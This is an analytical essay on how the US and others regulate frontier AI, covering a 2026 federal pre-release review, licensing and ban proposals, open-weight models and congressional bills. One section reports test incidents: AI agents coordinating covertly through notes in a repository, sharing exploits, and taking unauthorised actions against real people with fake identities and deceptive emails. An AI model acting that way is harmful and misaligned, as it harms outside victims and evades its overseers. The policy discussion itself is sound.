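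Anthropic had already experienced one of those when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over military uses of its models. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). Another federal court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

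A developer can reduce D by handing over a model while still running its own tests. But officials have asked for models as close to launch as possible, which leaves less work to do in parallel.

Submitting may not remove the risk either. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the directive still came. Developers know that a penalty is possible but not what would avoid it, so the p in V − C − pL stays above zero even for a company that is trying to cooperate. Calfee and Craswell described this problem for uncertain legal standards.

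A developer who disagrees also has almost no recourse. The executive order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. The government never published the June directive, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never one that covered every foreign national. The Act also exempts most decisions under it from the general statute for suing federal agencies. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but Anthropic negotiated instead. Industry representatives told Politico that they were afraid even to press for clarity, in case doing so brought export controls on them.

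### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

People who rarely agree have called this a licensing system. Ball, who helped write the administration's AI strategy, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order had really set up an involuntary approval regime, with requirements that nobody knew, including the administration. He was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in the matter, but he had made the argument about the order when Trump signed it, before either company's model was held back.

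The libertarian Cato Institute opposes an "FDA for AI", which would require approval before release, as for medicines. Yet Londoño (2026) argues in Cato's *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* that the present system might be worse. A drug company knows the technical grounds on which the FDA decides, receives reasons and can appeal. Fable was withdrawn and later returned, and the public did not learn why it had been too dangerous or why it was now safe enough. The comparison is sound, but Londoño also suggests that companies are punished for refusing tests, which doesn't fit Anthropic's account that it cooperated.

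Conner makes the argument from the left, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He worries most about favouritism. Under secret rules, officials could name one political party's committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other, or hold back a company's model while a rival's went on sale. He has no evidence that either has happened. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, judicial review and congressional override.

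An executive quoted by Politico called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". The comparison is unfair to Europe because the AI Act requires no licence for a general-purpose model, and any order to withdraw one can be challenged in court.

The White House official's denial is legally accurate, since no statute requires permission to release a model and the Commerce Department used a power that the executive order had left unchanged. But a developer with a model as capable as Mythos could not sensibly plan a launch without asking permission. Much of the critics' objection is that no published rule specifies what the developer must show.

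### The security case for acting

Officials were worried about a real danger. Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that a model had broken into another organisation's systems during testing. In OpenAI's case, agents running an unreleased model left one another notes in an internal software repository and began sharing partial exploits and dividing up the work. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its tests, including the use of fake identities and deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan (2026) describes these cases in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* and notes that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

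These facts support acting quickly, because a statute would have taken many months and a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before those flaws are fixed. It is sensible to use the trusted-partner stage to give defenders a few weeks' head start. There is also some justification for keeping the hacking test secret, because publishing it would reveal which abilities the government was looking for, and developers could train models to score just under the threshold. Ball himself called the administration's concerns "100 percent legitimate" but said it was probably overreacting.

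The security case does not explain all the secrecy, because officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish the deadlines, the list of reviewing agencies and how to contest a decision. A review before release also does not deal with the incidents Nolan describes, because all of them happened during testing, before or outside a public launch. The reported logs and limits on employees' access would help with such incidents, but only for the 30 days of the review.

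### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). At first sight this seems backwards, because review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Anthropic could switch off Fable for all its customers on the day the letter came, but no developer can recall a model from the computers of people who have downloaded it.

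There are practical reasons for the exemption. A voluntary American process cannot constrain Chinese developers, who make the best open models. American judges would probably be more suspicious of requiring a permit to publish a file than of requiring one to sell access to a service. Open models are also weaker for now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates how far they trail the leading closed models in hacking. On that estimate, holding back a closed model gives defenders about half a year to fix the flaws it finds before anyone can download a model of similar skill.

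Exemption could help or hurt a developer's ability to compete. An exempt developer avoids the delay and can catch up, but Nolan reports that open-source companies fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Some firms that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

### The six questions applied

The questions used for California's pistol laws separate these rules more clearly than their strictness does.

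| Question | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | EU AI Act | Federal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did officials state the aim? | Yes, to prevent catastrophes through published plans and incident reports | Yes, to limit systemic risks | Partly; the order promotes cyber defence and disclaims licensing |
| Can developers meet the standard? | Yes, though Illinois developers will need qualified auditors by 2028 | Probably, but "reduce the risks" leaves room for dispute | Outsiders can't tell, since the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished |
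| Who decides? | The developer decides on release; the state can seek a fine afterwards | The developer decides on release; the Commission can order a withdrawal afterwards | The NSA's director on coverage, several officials on the review, the Commerce Department on export controls |
| By when? | No release waits for an official | No release waits for an official | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model; no limit after that |
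| What appeal is there? | The state has to prove its case in court | The EU's courts | None under the order, and very little against an export-control letter |
| When does the rule expire? | No date in SB 53 or RAISE | No date, but the Commission must review the Act periodically | No date |

The European Commission can block AI models, and a similar power alarmed people in Washington. In the Commission's case, the law identifies who decides, requires reasons for the decision and lets a court review it. Anthropic, two of whose models were unavailable for nearly three weeks, says that a government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets a fair and transparent process. Several bills in Congress would create such a process.

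The last row matters more in the federal column than in the others. A future president could end the 30-day review by revoking Executive Order 14409, but the Commerce Department could still send another letter the same day.

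## Choose a design for a frontier AI rule

The federal review of 2026 held back new models although it had no published standard, and members of Congress have since drafted bills that would give the review a legal basis or replace it. Proposals for a frontier AI rule use four designs: an open ban, a ban that lasts until certain conditions hold, a licence before release, and disclosure that outside auditors check. Most bills combine two or more of these.

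### An open ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, the bill would bar anyone from developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face "the corporate death penalty".

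The case for an open ban is that nobody can learn by trial and error from a system that might escape human control, and penalties are no use if the first failure could be the last. An open ban also lets voters see what their representatives decided, and no official can quietly relax it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, in *Against AI Half Measures*, argue more broadly for banning the most dangerous systems. They complain that lawmakers who start with guardrails never ask whether some AI systems should exist at all, though their own concern is more with surveillance, manipulation and discrimination than with human extinction.

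Open bans on a future technology tend to define it poorly. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points to the bill's clause on "precursor" characteristics, those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, starting with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. Yet when announcing the bill, its sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

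Reason generally opposes technology regulation, but its reading of the bill seems right. The sponsors presented the bill as a permanent ban on a future technology and a temporary pause on advanced development, but its precursor clause would apparently make it a crime to possess models already on sale. Legislators can therefore ban something openly and still mislead people about the ban's scope.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI still. That is narrower, but the drafters would still have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary AI development. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that engineers at some frontier labs say current models already write most of the code for the next ones.

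### A ban until certain conditions hold

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

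This design protects as well as an open ban, but evidence can end the restriction. People who think superintelligence could never be safe can sign alongside people who expect scientists to make it safe in ten years. The design also puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence.

The weakness is that nobody is responsible for deciding when the conditions are met. A statute, unlike a campaign statement, has to specify how many dissenting scientists would prevent a consensus and whether public buy-in means a poll or a vote. Otherwise opponents of lifting the ban can always say that the consensus isn't broad enough, and the ban becomes permanent in practice.

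The pause in the Sanders bill has a more definite ending. Cappelletti reports that it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets safety rules, after which advanced systems would need federal approval. But if Congress never funded the department, or the department never finished its rules, the pause would continue without a vote to make it permanent. EPA's chemical reviews show how long an agency can take when applicants can't proceed until it decides. Requiring legislators to vote again on a set date would reduce this danger.

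### A licence before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop people from misusing a model once it is on sale, and copies can spread quickly. The 24 contributors, several of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, consider licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for training them. They warn that a badly balanced system could stifle innovation or move too slowly to keep up with AI.

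*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the process in more detail, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing applies for permission to train. It describes the model, predicts its abilities and agrees to security measures.
2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
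3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets out how the developer may release it and what monitoring must continue.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, is stricter. It would require licences for training models with more than 10²⁵ operations, for products built on those models, and for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that last threshold, so some universities would need a data-centre licence. The proposal would also ban some systems outright, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks.

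A licence makes the company that knows the model best prove that it is safe, and lets a regulator refuse before anyone is hurt. Licensing goes wrong when applicants can't tell what would satisfy the regulator, as happened to the makers of flavoured e-cigarettes. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues think this is especially likely for AI (*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*). A crash test can imitate common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no particular task, so regulators would have to write the test without knowing how people will use it.

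Guha and colleagues also raise the problem of updates. Developers revise their models often, partly to fix faults, and the regulator has to decide which revisions need a new licence. If a developer updates a model every month and each update needs a 30-day review, some version is always under review, which delays any security fixes it contains. The FDA has begun to address this for AI medical devices by approving a plan for future changes along with the device.

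### Disclosure with audits

Winter and Bullock think it is too early for any of these designs. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on preparing to regulate. Under their proposal, developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to a federal office. Auditors would check whether each policy is adequate and whether the company follows it, and the law would protect employees who report serious dangers.

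A reporting rule would place a light burden on companies. The one that the Biden administration proposed, and later officials abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Winter and Bullock argue that governments predict technology badly and that early rules are hard to undo. They also doubt that a ban would make the world safer, because research would continue in authoritarian countries and advanced AI might help prevent a war or a pandemic.

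The danger is that officials could learn of a serious problem but have no power to act on it. An auditor may conclude that a company's safety plan is worthless, but the company can still release the model unless another law stops it. Hartzog and colleagues say that industry has often turned audits and assessments into "a managerial box-checking exercise". Guha and colleagues say that no US agency was well placed to audit AI at the time, and that it is hard to keep outside auditors independent of the companies that pay them.

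Winter and Bullock accept that strict rules may become necessary, and they suggest rules that take effect only if a stated danger appears. Events since their April 2026 essay support part of their argument. They warned that an unprepared government might regulate incompetently, and the June export-control letter fits that description. But disclosure is no longer the only politically realistic option. By December, three bills that would allow dangerous models to be blocked were under consideration, and the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

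### When nobody can write the safety case

Licensing proposals usually depend on some form of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer of a weak model can argue that it can't do serious harm. For example, testers might find that people using the model get no closer to making a pathogen than people using a search engine. Once the model is capable enough, this argument fails, and the developer must show that the safeguards will hold against every determined user and that the model won't cause harm on its own.

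Nobody yet has a reliable way to show either. The main obstacles that *Certified Safe* identifies include writing a complete list of requirements and designing an experiment that reliably tests each one.

Some arithmetic shows why testing alone isn't enough. If a model fails catastrophically in a fraction r of conversations, the chance that n test conversations all go well is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below r, a tester needs about

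n ≈ 3/r

conversations without a failure. Suppose the model handles 100 million conversations a day, and the regulator will tolerate one catastrophe a year on average. Then r is one in 36.5 billion, and the developer needs about 110 billion clean tests, which equals three years of full use. The tests would also have to resemble real use, including the efforts of attackers who search for the one request that gets through.

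Drug regulators can rely on a few thousand patients because a bad reaction in one patient doesn't harm the others. Aircraft engineers can calculate the load on a wing from well-understood physics, so they don't depend on test flights alone. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a large neural network will behave.

If a licence required a safety case, regulators would approve weaker models and refuse stronger ones. Once models are capable enough that developers can no longer argue they are unable to do serious harm, the requirement is a de facto ban until someone finds a better argument that they are safe.

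Some advocates intend the rule to block systems that developers can't show to be safe. ControlAI lists systems without a safety case among its prohibitions, alongside superintelligence. Few people would think it unfair to keep a new bridge closed if engineers couldn't show that it would stand. On this view, a developer's failure to make the case is evidence that the system may be dangerous, not a fault in the procedure.

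Others think lawmakers should then say they are imposing a ban, because otherwise the bill gains the votes of legislators who expect approvals. Hartzog and colleagues want legislators to make the hard decisions themselves.

The two views are compatible. Legislators can require a safety case and state in the same law that they expect no model above a certain level to qualify yet. Some colleagues might then vote against it, but that would show there was never a majority for a ban. Legislators should also state how much risk they will accept, because a zero-risk standard would be impossible to meet whatever researchers discovered.

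### Open-weight models and California's SB 1047

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't switch off other people's copies or stop them from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. A rule requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy is therefore a de facto ban on open release, because they couldn't comply however much they spent.

California's legislators faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The early text required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. After open-source developers objected, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. This removed the impossible requirement to shut down copies held by others, but Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still warned in Fortune that August that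 the bill's "kill switch" would harm open-source development.

The critics had a better point about another clause. The bill still required developers to take reasonable care that neither a model nor altered copies of it created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, even if strangers made the changes, unless those strangers used more than $10 million worth of computing. A developer could comply easily if its model couldn't contribute to a catastrophe however people altered it, but no safeguard on a more dangerous model would survive its release. So the final bill would have effectively banned open release, but only for models above a certain level of danger.

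Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September for another reason, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings. Winter and Bullock have a related criticism. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have had to pass a new bill to lower the $100 million threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much faster.

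Some people who want strict controls accept a de facto ban on the most capable open models. They argue that nobody can secure a model that anyone can download, so an open model is safe only if it lacks dangerous abilities. They also argue that if everybody had a dangerous model at home, governments would end up policing every computer.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that open-weight models can last. He would not spend political effort on banning them now, though, because he expects governments to act after the first serious attack. He adds that people who support a rule for other reasons should admit the damage it does to open models.

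Alexander's advice about candour is good, but he understates the downside of waiting. A ban passed after an attack would stop later releases, and the model that the attacker used would still be on thousands of computers. He concedes that biological attacks might come without a small warning first.

Legislators can also write a duty that developers of open-weight models can meet. A developer could retrain its model as an attacker would, test the result and publish the weights only if the retrained model is still not dangerous. OpenAI did something similar for biology and hacking before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. If the model fails, the developer can't publish the weights, but it knows why and may still be able to sell access to the model.

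Liability can restore the effective ban. If developers had to pay for any harm that anyone caused with a copy of their model, L in V − C − pL would depend on what strangers did with it, and a company with assets to lose would probably stop publishing weights.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a new model earns an extra $500 million a month for six months, until rivals catch up. The head start is worth $3 billion.

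| Length of review | Income lost | Income left |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3 billion |
| 30 days | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| 3 months | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 6 months | $3 billion | $0 |

A 30-day review costs the developer a sixth of the income, and a six-month review costs all of it. If the model cost $2 billion to train, the developer loses money on any review longer than two months. A developer that expected a review that long would not train the model, even if the model were certain to pass.

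The figures in the table apply when rivals don't wait. If every developer faces the same 30 days, the rival's model also arrives a month later and the leader keeps its six-month lead. The leader then loses only the interest on money that arrives late, about $25 million at 10 per cent a year, instead of $500 million. A short, fixed review for all covered developers therefore does much less damage than one that officials can impose on a single company.

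The calculation also depends on how far ahead the leader is. Alexander puts the gap between the best closed and open models at about six months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put it at about three. With a three-month head start, the 30-day review costs a third of the income if rivals don't wait.

### Models made abroad

An American rule can't make a Chinese developer wait. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece on the June export controls, argues that such controls work only on something that exists in one place. In the week the US government restricted Anthropic's models, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released models that the piece calls comparable.

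"Comparable" is probably generous, since Epoch AI later estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in hacking. The piece also cites a British test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyber-attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in three. The test shows that a second American company was close behind, and the same American rule would apply to both.

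Substitution is still a serious objection to a long review. If an open model of similar ability appears within three to seven months, a longer review meant to prevent hacking mostly penalises the company that complied.

The objection is weaker against a ban on superintelligence. If the danger is that the system escapes control, a country that builds it first puts itself at risk along with everyone else. Foreign developers could still build it, so the Sanders bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. Without such agreements, an American ban would delay superintelligence by roughly the length of the American lead.

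### Whether a licence favours large companies

Guha and colleagues warn that licensing can protect established companies from competition. One reason is that the cost of applying is largely fixed. If an application costs $30 million, a developer with revenue of $500 million a month earns that much in two days, while one with revenue of $2 million a month needs 15 months. The established company may also keep selling its older models without a licence while a newcomer waits for its first, as gunmakers in California kept selling pistols already on the roster.

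OpenAI's role in the licensing proposal gives some reason to suspect self-interest. Sam Altman, its chief executive, recommended licensing to the Senate in 2023, and OpenAI staff helped write the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. But a company can support a rule that helps it and still be right about the danger, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence against licensing. Leading developers also lose the most from delay, because it can erode their head start.

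High thresholds address much of the complaint about costs. *Certified Safe* considers it an advantage that few companies can afford frontier training, because the regulator would have few models to check. But as training gets cheaper, the threshold will cover smaller and smaller companies unless somebody keeps raising it.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that if AI becomes powerful enough to be catastrophic, rules on developing models could leave a few organisations with abilities that nobody else has. A licence that applies only at release makes this worse, because a company could use a model internally for months before the public gets access. Like the federal review, such a licence would also do little about break-ins during testing. To avoid both problems, regulators have to cover internal use as well as sales.

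### Who has to go to court

In September 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would give AI developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) covers the same talks and reports that the commerce secretary could also ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps.

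In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) describes nearly the opposite arrangement, in which the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| | Senate talks | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|
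| Who must start the court case | The developer | The government |
| What someone must show | The developer, on request, that it is taking reasonable steps | The government, that a catastrophe is imminent |
| Where the model is while the judge decides | Probably off the market | On the market |

If the case takes three months, a developer overtaken by rivals in the meantime loses $1.5 billion under the Senate plan, on the figures above, even if it wins. The public is exposed to a dangerous model for those three months under Anthropic's plan, even if the government wins. It is also hard to prove that a danger is "imminent", since a model that could help to design a pathogen may be dangerous for years before anyone uses it that way. Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own plan, and safety advocates thought its bill was too weak.

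A temporary order would divide the risk more evenly. The government could block a model at once, but the order would lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. A mistaken order would cost the developer at most about $230 million, and the public would be protected while the judge reviewed the evidence.

The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Other members of Congress went further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

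| Proposal | What happens before release | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The developer needs approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by two Democrats and a Republican) | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Independent organisations |

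The SAFE draft is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and it covers internal use. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. In the meantime, officials might be able to stop a model without a published standard, which is what Anthropic complained about in June. The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues observe that the regulator could in effect use these two powers to ban fully automated AI research. Members who want that ban could write it into the bill and vote on it.

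### Drafting choices

Whichever design legislators choose, they can decide most of the disputed points in the text.

1. Name the evidence. The law or the regulator should publish the tests, the results that count as a pass and the amount of risk that is acceptable. Officials may keep the questions in a hacking test secret. They should be able to update the tests, but a developer should be able to rely on the version in force when it applied.
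2. Set a deadline and pay for it. Thirty days is plausible for a review that gives defenders a head start, and the same period should apply to every covered developer. The law also has to fund enough reviewers to meet it.
3. Choose the default outcome by the level of danger. If a model resembles one that has already passed, silence should mean approval. If early tests reveal a dangerous ability, silence should mean that the model waits, and the developer should be able to ask a judge to order a decision.
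4. Provide an appeal that is quick enough to matter. Officials should give written reasons, and a judge should see any classified evidence in private. A rule that covers the publication of open weights needs this most, since American courts may treat it as a restraint on speech.
5. Add an expiry date. Two or three years would force Congress to look again at thresholds and tests that will probably be out of date. The renewal should have its own vote, so that members can't pass it unnoticed inside a spending bill, as they do with the clause on edited embryos.
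6. Say so if the rule is meant to stop something. For a licence that nobody can obtain yet, one sentence would do: "Congress expects that no developer can currently meet this standard for models above this level, and intends that nobody release one until a developer can." If the rule would also end the open release of the most capable models, the law should state that too.
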